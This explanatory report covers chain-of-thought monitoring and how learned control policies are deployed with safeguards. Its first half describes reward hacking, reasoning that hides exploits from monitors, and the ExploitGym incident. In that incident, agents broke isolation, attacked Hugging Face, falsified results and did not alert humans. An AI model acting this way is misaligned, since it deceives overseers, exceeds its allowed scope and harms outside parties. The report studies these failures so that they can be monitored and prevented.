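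Higher accuracy does not show that a model's explanations have improved. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measures whether the model uses its written reasoning to reach the answer, and whether that reasoning is sufficient to reach it. Rewarding only correct answers could raise accuracy without improving either property. Adding rewards for both properties helped, as did first training the model on a small set of expert solutions.

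### Text a model needs and text that justifies an answer

A model that multiplies 17 by 24 may write 340 + 68 = 408. To test whether it uses the written numbers, a researcher can change 340 to 350 and let the model continue. If the answer becomes 418, the model is using them. If the answer stays at 408, the model may have computed the product before writing anything, or it may have corrected the error.

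*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) creates the contrast on purpose with two prompts. Under the first, a model must solve a problem step by step. Under the second, it receives the correct answer and must write clear, convincing reasoning that leads to it. The two texts can look alike, but the model had to find the answer only in the first case.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) distinguishes three ways a model's written reasoning can be unfaithful. The model may be justifying an answer it has already reached. It may need to write something in order to compute, even though the words don't describe the computation. Or the useful information may lie in the exact choice of words, where a reader wouldn't see it. Each needs its own test. Planted hints can expose justifications written after the answer was reached, and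 altering or deleting steps shows whether the model depends on them. Rewording the text while keeping its meaning should leave performance unchanged unless the particular words matter.

The difference affects how far a monitor can rely on the written reasoning. A model that has to write down a long plan to carry it out will have difficulty leaving the plan out of its reasoning, but a habit that requires no reasoning, such as giving overlong answers, may never appear there.

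### Planting a hint

In the most common test of faithfulness, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint such as "a professor thinks the answer is C", and keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer. The score is the share of those cases in which the chain of thought acknowledges the hint. If the model switches on 30 of 100 questions and mentions the hint in 12 of those cases, the score is 40%. The other 70 questions don't count because there is no sign that the hint affected the model's answers.

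In an early comparison, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), Chua and Evans found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described a hint's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Later in 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint and found lower rates of acknowledgement, 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). Unfaithful explanations tended to be longer than faithful ones, so a long explanation is not good evidence that it is faithful.

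Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models. Each answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about 29% of those with a hint.

| Test | Model | Influential hints acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Chua and Evans, 2025 | DeepSeek model without reasoning training | 7% |
| Chua and Evans, 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 59% |
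| Anthropic, 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
| Young, 2026 | Seed-1.6-Flash (lowest of 12) | 39.7% |
| Young, 2026 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (highest of 12) | 89.9% |

Young tested a different set of models, so the higher scores from 2026 don't establish that models have become more faithful. Only DeepSeek-R1 was also in Anthropic's test, and its two scores from 2025 show how much the result depends on the test. The result also depends on the counting method. When Young applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

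Comparisons within Young's experiment are more informative. Models acknowledged 35.5% of hints that appealed to consistency and 53.9% of hints that invited them to agree with the user. A model's family and training method predicted its acknowledgment rate better than its size did. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this to mean that models suppress what they have recognised. Final answers are usually much shorter, which could explain part of the gap. Either way, a customer who sees only the final answer misses most of the acknowledgments.

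A high score on this test covers only one kind of planted influence. Influences that nobody planted are harder to check. The basic difficulty, as *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) states, is that researchers have no separate view of the model's real reasoning to compare with the text.

### When a coding agent satisfies only the tests

Reward hacking means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent for a function that takes the morning and afternoon electricity prices and returns how much cooling to buy in the morning. Three tests check that the function returns 12.5 units for prices of 1 and 3, zero for 2 and 2, and 12.5 for 3 and 5.

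The agent writes a function that returns 12.5 for the two tested price pairs that require it, and zero otherwise. The function passes every test and earns the full reward, but it gives the wrong answer for 7 of the 25 combinations of whole-number prices from 1 to 5. At prices of 1 and 2, for instance, the building would pay 20 instead of 12.5.

The reward itself is faulty here, unlike in goal misgeneralisation, so further training strengthens the wrong behaviour. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes a case from real training. The company asked an agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a way to access the original and copied it, and the training program rewarded the copy.

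Whether the reasoning reveals such behaviour depends partly on how the model learned it. According to Young, when models in Anthropic's 2025 experiments had learned through training to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning disclosed this in less than 2% of cases.

In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained pairs of models on identical prompts, giving one model in each pair a correct reward and the other a faulty one. In the coding task, models with the faulty reward received it only for programs that passed some but not all of the ten tests. In a second task, they received it for exceeding a stated word limit, and in a third, for preferring answers by Google's Gemini to equally good ones by Claude.

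The models learned to exploit the faulty rewards. They produced the rewarded kind of faulty program in 59% to 67% of attempts, compared with 11% to 15% for the correctly trained models, and exploited the other two rewards at least 93% of the time. Their reasoning still mostly discussed the task as stated. Some wrote about staying within the word limit and then produced answers three times too long. A monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the exploits on average.

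Yan and Hewitt also scored how well the monitor could tell which reward a model had trained on. They multiplied the share of attempts it flagged from wrongly trained models by the share it passed from correctly trained models. A perfect monitor would score 1 and a coin toss 0.25. The monitor averaged 0.17 because it rarely flagged anything.

The faulty rewards were artificial. Real tests rarely penalise a program for being fully correct. A model can learn to write long answers without planning to, whereas an exploit that takes many steps to find would probably leave more trace in the text. The experiment used three fairly small open models, so the 18% may not hold for the largest ones.

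Yan and Hewitt's rewards depended only on the output, yet the reasoning was still uninformative, which shows that the problem can arise without any pressure on the reasoning itself. Davies and Bearman warn that penalising particular content in the chain of thought can teach a model to leave out its intentions while still acting on them. A developer can reduce that danger by hiding the reasoning from the automated graders that assign rewards, but this may not make the reasoning informative.

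Their remedy was to give the model a description of what its reward seemed to favour. A language model wrote the description by comparing attempts that had earned different rewards. Adding it to the prompts during training improved the two measures of monitoring by 24 and 42 percentage points on average. One coding model then wrote that it needed to produce a buggy solution. The method makes a bad goal visible but doesn't correct the reward.

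### GPT-6 Astra's reasoning became less informative

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, a leading commercial model, has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it (*Safety overview*, 2026). The Stack quotes the model's system card, the safety document published with it, as describing "a substantial decrease" in monitorability. The decrease remained when the monitor could see the model's actions as well as its reasoning.

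Astra sometimes escaped detection when testers told it to, but OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary text. The company also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

That last comparison is hard to interpret if the flags depended partly on the reasoning. Suppose Sol misbehaves in 100 tasks and the monitor catches 80 of them. If Astra misbehaves just as often but the monitor catches only 40, the number of flags falls by half. OpenAI's other alignment tests make it less likely that this explains the whole improvement. A similar difficulty affects OpenAI's measure of how often Astra reasons about being graded or monitored. In a September revision of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI emphasised that this measure counts only what the model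 writes down.

One possible cause is that Astra relies less on the text. Davies and Bearman note that Astra can complete a much larger set of tasks without written reasoning. They also cite press reports that it uses a "looped" design, which lets a model do more computation internally before it writes. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies might extend the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning.

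Other developers have reported milder changes. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models, though its reasoning was still legible and informative. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its chain of thought than an earlier version. The companies use different tests, so these statements can't be used to rank the models.

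### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concludes that the agents' main aim was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, so they looked for a way to make a false solution pass. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by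 any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

The agents already had answers the real scorer would have accepted. They wrongly believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by cheating. Their search for information about this imagined check led to the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI gives a different motive, saying that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". The investigators' data partly explain the disagreement. They had AI agents label the apparent motives of 100 attackers, allowing several labels each. Of these attackers, 97 were labelled as seeking information about the scorer and 89 as seeking solutions or other agents' work, so at least 86 received both labels. When only one primary motive was allowed, the label was the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' work for about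 30%. Wijk and colleagues think the two motives are often hard to separate. On either account the agents were reward hacking, and both reports found that they aimed their deception mainly at automated checks and rarely at people.

The chains of thought made these motives much easier to tell apart. An agent that downloads private test data may want the answers or may want to learn how the scorer treats them, and the download looks the same in both cases. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with the original reasoning. That reasoning also showed that agents often knew they were exceeding their instructions. One agent wrote that "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it", and decided to continue. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one.

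The evidence has several weaknesses. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. That model made errors they sometimes caught only later, and about 5% of the agents in the incident were copies of it. The investigators also didn't have time to check the motive labels carefully. OpenAI could redact the report, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

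The record of actions was not fully reliable either. About 7% of the transcripts contained results agents had falsified. The falsifications that investigators found were small and obvious tests, but the investigators couldn't rule out subtler cases. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements conflict unless those logs differ from the transcripts the investigators received.

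It is also uncertain whether the stated motives were the real causes. The agents showed little interest in altering their reasoning, which makes it less likely that they wrote it to mislead a reader. But a sincere-looking explanation can still be a justification after the fact. A better test would rerun the agents after truthfully telling them that the scorer checks only the answer. If the attacks became rare, that would support the investigators' account. They could not run this test on the main model involved because it was an internal research model they could not query.

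### How much a clean transcript is worth

The incident is the best argument for monitoring written reasoning. OpenAI says its present monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This claim comes from the company's own review after the event, but it is plausible because the agents wrote openly about cheating. The failure occurred because the system wasn't covering these tests at the time, not because the reasoning was unreadable. OpenAI also used old chains of thought to discover that cheating had increased during training. No probe or saliency map has yet explained an incident of this size.

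The argument against relying on the text alone is that it can become less useful without anyone noticing. Gizmodo points out that OpenAI researchers had co-written a 2025 paper that called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to oversee AI agents. After testing Astra, OpenAI wrote that the results underscored the need for methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

Both positions are right, because an alarm can be much stronger evidence than the absence of one. Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs involve reward hacking, and a monitor flags 18% of those and 1% of the rest. It raises 27 alarms, of which 18 are correct, so an alarm raises the probability of hacking from 10% to 67%. Of the 973 runs without an alarm, 82 still involve hacking, so the absence of an alarm lowers the probability only from 10% to 8.4%. If the monitor caught 90% of hacks, it would lower the probability to 1.1%.

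A safety argument based on clean transcripts therefore needs a measured detection rate, which can't be calculated from those transcripts alone. Testers have to create cases in which they already know the model misbehaved, as Yan and Hewitt did, and repeat the measurement for each new model. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers publish the share of harmful behaviour that monitors miss, and compare monitors given only actions, only reasoning, or both. They propose five indicators and found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each report some but not all of them. Outsiders also need the original reasoning to check the figures, but developers have so far given it only to selected evaluators, on agreed terms.

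## Running a learned policy in the field

No test or explanation covers every situation a policy will encounter in use, so companies usually give it control in stages and keep a way to take that control back.

### From advice to control

At first, the policy only gives advice, and a person decides whether to follow it. That person can account for information the policy lacks, such as a booking for 300 guests. But people don't follow every recommendation. In the pre-cooling example, buying ahead saves 17.5 a day, so an operator who follows the advice on 60% of days saves only 10.5 a day on average. Advice also becomes impractical when a decision is due every five minutes.

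Limited control lets the policy act alone, but only in one building, for a few hours, or on one setting. This limits the damage from faults that testing missed. Suppose a company has ten buildings and a policy that fills the store every morning whatever the price. If the electricity company swaps the morning and afternoon prices, the fault costs 27.5 a day in a one-building trial and 275 a day in a full launch. But if the policy works, the company gives up savings of 157.5 a day in the other nine buildings during the trial.

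A hard limit on actions applies no matter how good the policy's estimates look. If the company caps the morning purchase at 8 units, the store-filling policy's bill falls from 37.5 to 27.6 on a day with swapped prices, but rises from 12.5 to 18.8 on a day with normal prices. The cap saves 9.9 in the first case and adds 6.3 in the second, so it lowers the average bill only if prices are swapped on more than 39% of days. Tight limits make more sense when a bad action could damage equipment or hurt someone.

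A fallback controller, usually the rules that the policy replaced, takes over when the policy breaks a limit or stops sending actions. While the fallback runs, the company gets only the old performance. If the learned policy saves 10% but the fallback runs a fifth of the time, the saving drops to 8%. The company also has to maintain the old rules and keep staff who understand them.

Monitoring checks for conditions that differ from those in training, such as a faulty sensor or a new tenant. Its drawback is false alarms. Checking 24 readings every five minutes means 6,912 checks a day. If one check in 10,000 raises a false alarm, the policy hands control to the fallback unnecessarily about five times a week.

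Retraining adapts the policy to new conditions, but the new policy may fail in new ways and needs its own tests. Retraining works only if the recent data are varied enough, so the policy has to keep exploring while in use.

### Cooling Google's data centres

In 2016, DeepMind and Google developed a system that recommended cooling settings to the staff of Google's data centres. DeepMind announced that the system had cut the cooling bill by 40%. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), managers decided whether to carry out each recommendation.

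*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the next system, which changed the settings itself. Operators had told the developers that following the advice took too much effort. Every five minutes, the new system read thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of possible actions on energy use and temperature, and chose the most efficient action that met its safety limits.

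Google gave the system eight safety mechanisms. The software discarded any action whose effects it could not predict confidently. It checked the chosen action against the operators' limits, and a separate control system in the data centre checked it again, which gave some protection against faults in the central software. If the system broke a limit, control passed smoothly to a neutral state. Operators could also take over at any time, and the older rules remained available.

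When autonomous control began, cooling efficiency was 12% better than its historical level, and nine months later it was about 30% better. Over roughly the same period, the training data grew from about 12 million examples to more than 80 million. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to the extra data. Averaging performance over twelve months reduced the effect of the seasons, but a comparison with the past can't rule out other causes, such as new equipment.

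The 40% saving with the advisory system was in the cooling bill, while the 30% saving under direct control was in the power needed for each unit of cooling. The two figures therefore can't be compared to work out how much was lost in the move from advice to control. Gamble and Gao do accept that they gave up some savings by restricting the new system to a narrower range of settings.

It is also debatable whether Google's system used reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* doesn't count it as a confirmed case, because it may have been a form of predictive control. Engineers from DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane later wrote that their own reinforcement learning algorithm was similar to Google's. Calling it reinforcement learning seems reasonable, though a short-sighted value function differs little from a prediction model with an optimiser.

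A separate Google project controlled temperature and airflow on a server floor. *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control* (Lu, Ryu and colleagues, 2018) reports that an agent that learned a model of the floor could regulate it safely within a few hours. A method that needs months of data is harder to justify where engineers can learn a usable model that quickly.

### Trials in two commercial buildings

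Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) provide the stronger evidence on cooling in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, because they alternated the learned controller with a conventional one. They tested the controller at two sites, a university campus and a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. At each site, a central plant chills water to cool the buildings. The agent controlled 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps in use, and its reward was the negative of the plant's energy use.

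Every five minutes, the agent considered up to 100,000 combinations of settings. Ten neural networks predicted the energy each combination would use over the next 15 minutes, along with 24 readings that had to stay within limits. The agent added the standard deviation of the ten predictions to their average before comparing the total with an upper limit. If the water must not exceed 45°F, a combination with an average prediction of 44.2°F passes when the standard deviation is 0.5°F, for a total of 44.7°F, but is rejected when it is 1°F, for a total of 45.2°F. The added margin protects against poor predictions where data are scarce, but it can also exclude the safe combination that uses the least energy.

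The 15-minute horizon covers only three decisions. The networks learned from recorded energy use over that period and did not bootstrap, so errors could not accumulate over long chains of estimates. But an agent with this horizon can't learn to start cooling a building six hours before it needs it.

Trane's rule-based controller and the agent alternated daily for about three months. Luo and colleagues discarded the two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and demand for cooling. The agent used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and it kept to the comfort limits about as often as the controller did.

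Engineers had tuned the rules before the trial, so savings at an ordinary plant might be larger. But the agent saved less in hot weather and under heavy demand, when the machines run close to full capacity and the agent has few choices. The trials took place as the weather changed between warm and cool, so savings could be smaller in a hot summer.

Luo and colleagues also retrained the networks every day and fixed the software during the trials, so the results reflect a controller that the team kept improving, not the quality of any single policy. Savings grew over time, but nobody can tell how much of that growth came from extra data, software fixes or cooler weather.

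### What the engineers had to fix

Data were the main difficulty. Each site supplied about 300 examples a day, and the engineers had no accurate simulator. They had almost a year of older records, but the rule-based controller had kept choosing the same settings. The networks learned to predict energy use from weather and demand while ignoring the agent's actions. Their average error was still low, but the agent couldn't use them to choose between actions because their predictions were the same for every action.

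The engineers found this fault by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the prediction changed as they expected. For example, running two chillers instead of one wastes energy when demand is low but saves it when demand is high. They combined dozens of such checks into one score, which became the main basis for deciding whether to deploy a new model. They also chose a small set of inputs for each prediction and eventually trained only on data from the agent's own decisions, even though the old controller had supplied about ten times as much data.

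Writing down the safety limits was harder than expected. The building managers could recognise a bad situation but had never had to list every rule in advance. The final list had 59 limits on actions as well as the 24 on readings. The agent could always obey the limits on actions, but it could obey the limits on readings only if its predictions were right. Some combinations of rules left it no permitted action. The engineers also noticed that the old controller was using good settings that the agent's rules prohibited, and Trane relaxed those rules.

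Conditions also changed during the trial. Dirt makes chillers less efficient until someone cleans them, and sensors drift until someone recalibrates them. At one point, a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the main sensor that the limit applied to. The agent learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which produced water at the permitted 45°F. This worked, but if a technician had recalibrated the chiller's sensor, the same setting would have produced water at 47°F, above the limit. Routine maintenance can therefore make a good policy unsafe until it is retrained, so maintenance staff need to tell the team that runs the policy about the work they do.

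The agent had about a minute to make each decision. Without limits, even a coarse search would have covered some 10 million combinations, so the engineers used the limits to discard most of them early. They also used hand-written rules, rather than the agent, to choose how many chillers to run, because chillers could not switch on and off more than once every two hours, well beyond the agent's 15-minute horizon.

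Control returned to the old rules if the agent had no permitted action or broke a limit by more than a set amount. Either company could also switch the agent off. Luo and colleagues could not test how much each fix contributed, because the trials were too short and the conditions too variable. They concluded that no standard algorithm would have worked without substantial changes.

### Loon's balloons

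Loon, a subsidiary of Google's parent Alphabet, used balloons in the stratosphere to provide internet access. A balloon could steer only by moving up or down, so its controller had to find heights where the wind blew in a useful direction. The controller could measure the wind only where the balloon was or had just been, and forecasts for other places were often wrong.

*Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning* (Bellemare, Candido and colleagues, 2020) describes a controller trained to keep balloons near a chosen location. The controller learned by a form of Q-learning that estimates the range of possible returns as well as their average. Training used tens of millions of hours of simulated flight, according to *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido, 2020), written by Loon's chief technology officer.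 One real balloon would need more than a thousand years to fly 10 million hours.

Candido estimates that brute-force planning would mean comparing about 3⁹⁶⁰ sequences of decisions, or 960 choices in a row with three options each. Park doubted that current Q-learning scales readily beyond about 100 meaningful decisions. Loon's result shows that Q-learning can work over many decisions when a good simulator exists. It doesn't refute Park, because a single choice hardly moves a balloon and the simulator could supply fresh experience on demand.

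The first real flight took place above Peru in July 2019. One balloon used the learned controller, and another nearby used StationSeeker, which engineers had refined over many years. The learned controller kept its balloon closer to the target throughout the test. Because each controller flew only one balloon, the test was mainly evidence that the policy could cope with real winds.

A larger test followed over the Pacific, at a place where StationSeeker was known to work very well. Over 39 days, the learned controller flew balloons for a total of nearly 3,000 hours, with about three in the air at a time on average. It kept them within 50 km of the target more often than StationSeeker did and used less power. StationSeeker tended to move quickly towards the target, overshoot and turn back. The learned controller let them drift anywhere inside the 50 km circle, which left more solar energy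 for communications.

Loon surrounded the neural network with a separate safety layer and then put the network into regular use. Most of the computation was done before the flights, so choosing an action took only a quick calculation. Candido reports that the transition was unusually smooth. But Loon closed in 2021, which left little time to learn how well the controller would cope with years of changing weather and equipment.

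A more recent paper, *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping* (2025), describes a controller for LIGO, an American gravitational wave observatory. Engineers train a policy in a model fitted to measurements of the instrument, rather than in a general simulator, and then convert the policy into code that runs fast enough for the real instrument. The reward is the product of several scores between 0 and 1. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give a reward of about 0.08, so good results on two measures can't make up for a bad one on the third. A model fitted to one machine should reduce the gap between simulation and reality, although engineers may need to refit it when the machine changes.

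### Systems that learn from customers

Alibaba's online marketplace Tmall uses reinforcement learning to decide how much stock to order. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method now covers the whole platform. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* gives the scale as more than 100,000 products and over a million combinations of product and warehouse.

The neural network sets a target for total stock, and the system orders the difference between the target and the stock already in the warehouse or on its way. If the target is 120 units, with 40 in the warehouse and 50 on the way, the system orders 30. This follows a classic rule for managing stock, so staff can judge whether a target looks sensible even though they can't follow how the network calculated it. The rule also made training easier. One algorithm needed 32 attempts at finding good settings to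 beat a rival method without the rule, but only 7 with it. However, the rule doesn't prevent the network from setting an absurd target.

Alibaba retrains the policy about every six weeks on the latest 90 days of data. It measured the results in three ways:

| Test | Comparison | Change in days of stock held | Change in share of days out of stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, July 2024 | Other products, before and after | −9.53 days | −0.83 percentage points |
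| Full launch, April 2025 | Simulation of the old policy | −1 day (international), −2 days (domestic) | None |
| July and August 2025, international products | Same months in 2024 | −20% | No notable change |

The full launch is the most useful guide to what another company might gain. Alibaba hand-picked the products for the pilot, a tenth of its international range, which may explain why the pilot's effect was so much larger. The year-on-year comparison could reflect other changes in the business. Even the launch figures depend on a simulation of what the old policy would have done. Alibaba estimates that it holds about 350 million yuan less stock, which saves about 13 million yuan a year in capital costs.

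Facebook has used a system that decides whether to send or drop each possible notification and learns from live users every day. The first version learned only from the old system's records, and in an A/B test it started out no better than that system. It improved as more of its data came from its own decisions. A separate controller kept the number of notifications close to the old level, so the new policy couldn't raise activity just by sending more.

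Learning from customers can reduce performance even when every action is within safe limits. To improve the program that bids in ad auctions on behalf of advertisers, Meta collected varied data by randomly changing the bids on a fraction of its traffic for two weeks, which reduced performance there by about half a percent. The final policy improved performance by 0.17% in one test and 0.16% in another. If Meta had collected data on all its traffic, the gain would have taken about six weeks to make up for the loss.

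Meta discarded the neural networks after training. It kept its existing bidding formula and changed only a couple of dozen numbers in it, which staff could inspect. The changes were therefore easy to reverse, but the policy could improve only as far as the formula allowed.

### How the cases compare

The table puts the main cases side by side. The costs of a mistake are plausible examples, not losses that the companies reported.

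| Case | Source of experience | Horizon | Cost of a mistake | Explanation available to operators | Safeguards | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres | Live operation | Not stated | Overheated servers | None described | Two sets of limits, automatic fallback, human override | About 30% better efficiency than in the past |
| Two commercial sites | Records and live operation | 3 decisions | Discomfort, equipment wear | Engineers compared its choices with the old rules | 83 limits, fallback, off switch | 9% and 13% less energy |
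| Loon | Simulator | About 960 decisions | Lost internet service | None described, but engineers could study flight paths | Separate safety layer | More time in range, less power |
| Alibaba | Sales and stock records | Weeks | Empty shelves or excess stock | A target stock level | Familiar ordering rule, regular retraining | 1 to 2 fewer days of stock |
| Meta bidding | Records with random variation | Up to a week of one-minute steps | Millions of dollars within hours | A familiar formula with new numbers | Small changes to a trusted rule, live tests | 0.16% and 0.17% |

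The methods can't be ranked by their gains because the starting points differ so much. A 0.17% gain over a well-tuned bidding system may be harder to achieve than a 13% gain over a set of cooling rules.

To make their systems safe, these companies limited what the neural network could change, checked its output or kept a simpler controller ready. None relied on a full explanation of the network. This approach is reasonable when a bad action is easy to recognise. It works less well when each action looks acceptable but a long series of them does harm, as when a policy gradually leaves too few drivers in one part of a city.

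Explanations mattered more when people had to carry out the decisions. China Lodging Group, a Chinese hotel chain, tested reinforcement learning in five hotels in 2015. Its managers would not follow a room allocation they could not explain, so the agent recommended only an average discount of 10%, 20% or 30%, and a conventional optimiser allocated the rooms. Revenue per available room rose 11.8% compared with a weighted combination of similar hotels, although five hotels are a small sample. The chain adopted the system, which suggests that giving an agent less to decide can make people more willing to use it.

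### The people a learned policy needs

Each safeguard needs someone to run it. Bunch, Hou and colleagues (2024) examined this problem for the American research organisation RAND in *Risk Assessment of Reinforcement Learning AI Systems*. They considered whether the US Department of Defense could use reinforcement learning to help commanders make a few important decisions in large, complicated operations.

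Bunch and colleagues identified three main obstacles. The department has difficulty hiring and keeping specialists, whom private companies pay well. The data needed for training grow with the size of the task and may exceed what the department can supply. And people may not trust recommendations about a process too large for them to evaluate. Bunch and colleagues found published remedies for individual problems, but none that solved all the problems likely to arise together in a broad military application. They recommended establishing what advantage reinforcement learning has over existing technology before applying it, and starting with small, narrow tasks.

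Experience in industry supports that advice. Every policy in the table controls a narrow part of a larger system, and engineers in the cooling trials still had to work closely with building managers for months. Military commanders also don't get the frequent feedback on their decisions that helped these projects.

If it applies to all revenue, a gain of 0.17% is worth $17 million a year to a business with $10 billion in revenue, but only $17,000 to one with $10 million, which would not pay for one engineer. This helps explain why almost all the confirmed deployments in the survey come from a few very large technology companies.

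A safety regulator or insurer outside those companies may also require evidence that the system is safe. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for assuring the safety of learned components in physical systems. Safety is harder to prove when a system is hard to model, because nobody can check the policy's actions against reliable predictions.

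### The systems nobody writes about

Published deployments are a selected sample, because companies have good reasons to describe a success and few to describe a system they switched off. Suppose 40 companies test policies that make no difference, each using a 95% confidence interval. On average, one of them will find a statistically significant gain by chance. If only that company publishes, readers will see its gain and none of the other 39 results.

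The survey found few cases with enough documentation to confirm that a learned policy had run in production. Many papers that describe their work as real-world report only simulations or tests on historical data. In finance, the survey found only tests on historical data, and in healthcare it found no confirmed deployments. In the confirmed cases, gains over established methods were typically 1% or 2%.

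Accounts of abandoned systems are rare, and the algorithm is not always the reason given. Loon's controller performed well but went out of use when the company closed. DiDi left one learned component out of its large-scale launch because its software had no simple way to supply the real-time performance data the component needed. The cooling trials lasted about three months at each site, and the survey counts them as field experiments, not a lasting deployment. A buyer should therefore ask a supplier how many customers have stopped using its system, and why, as well as how much the remaining customers save.
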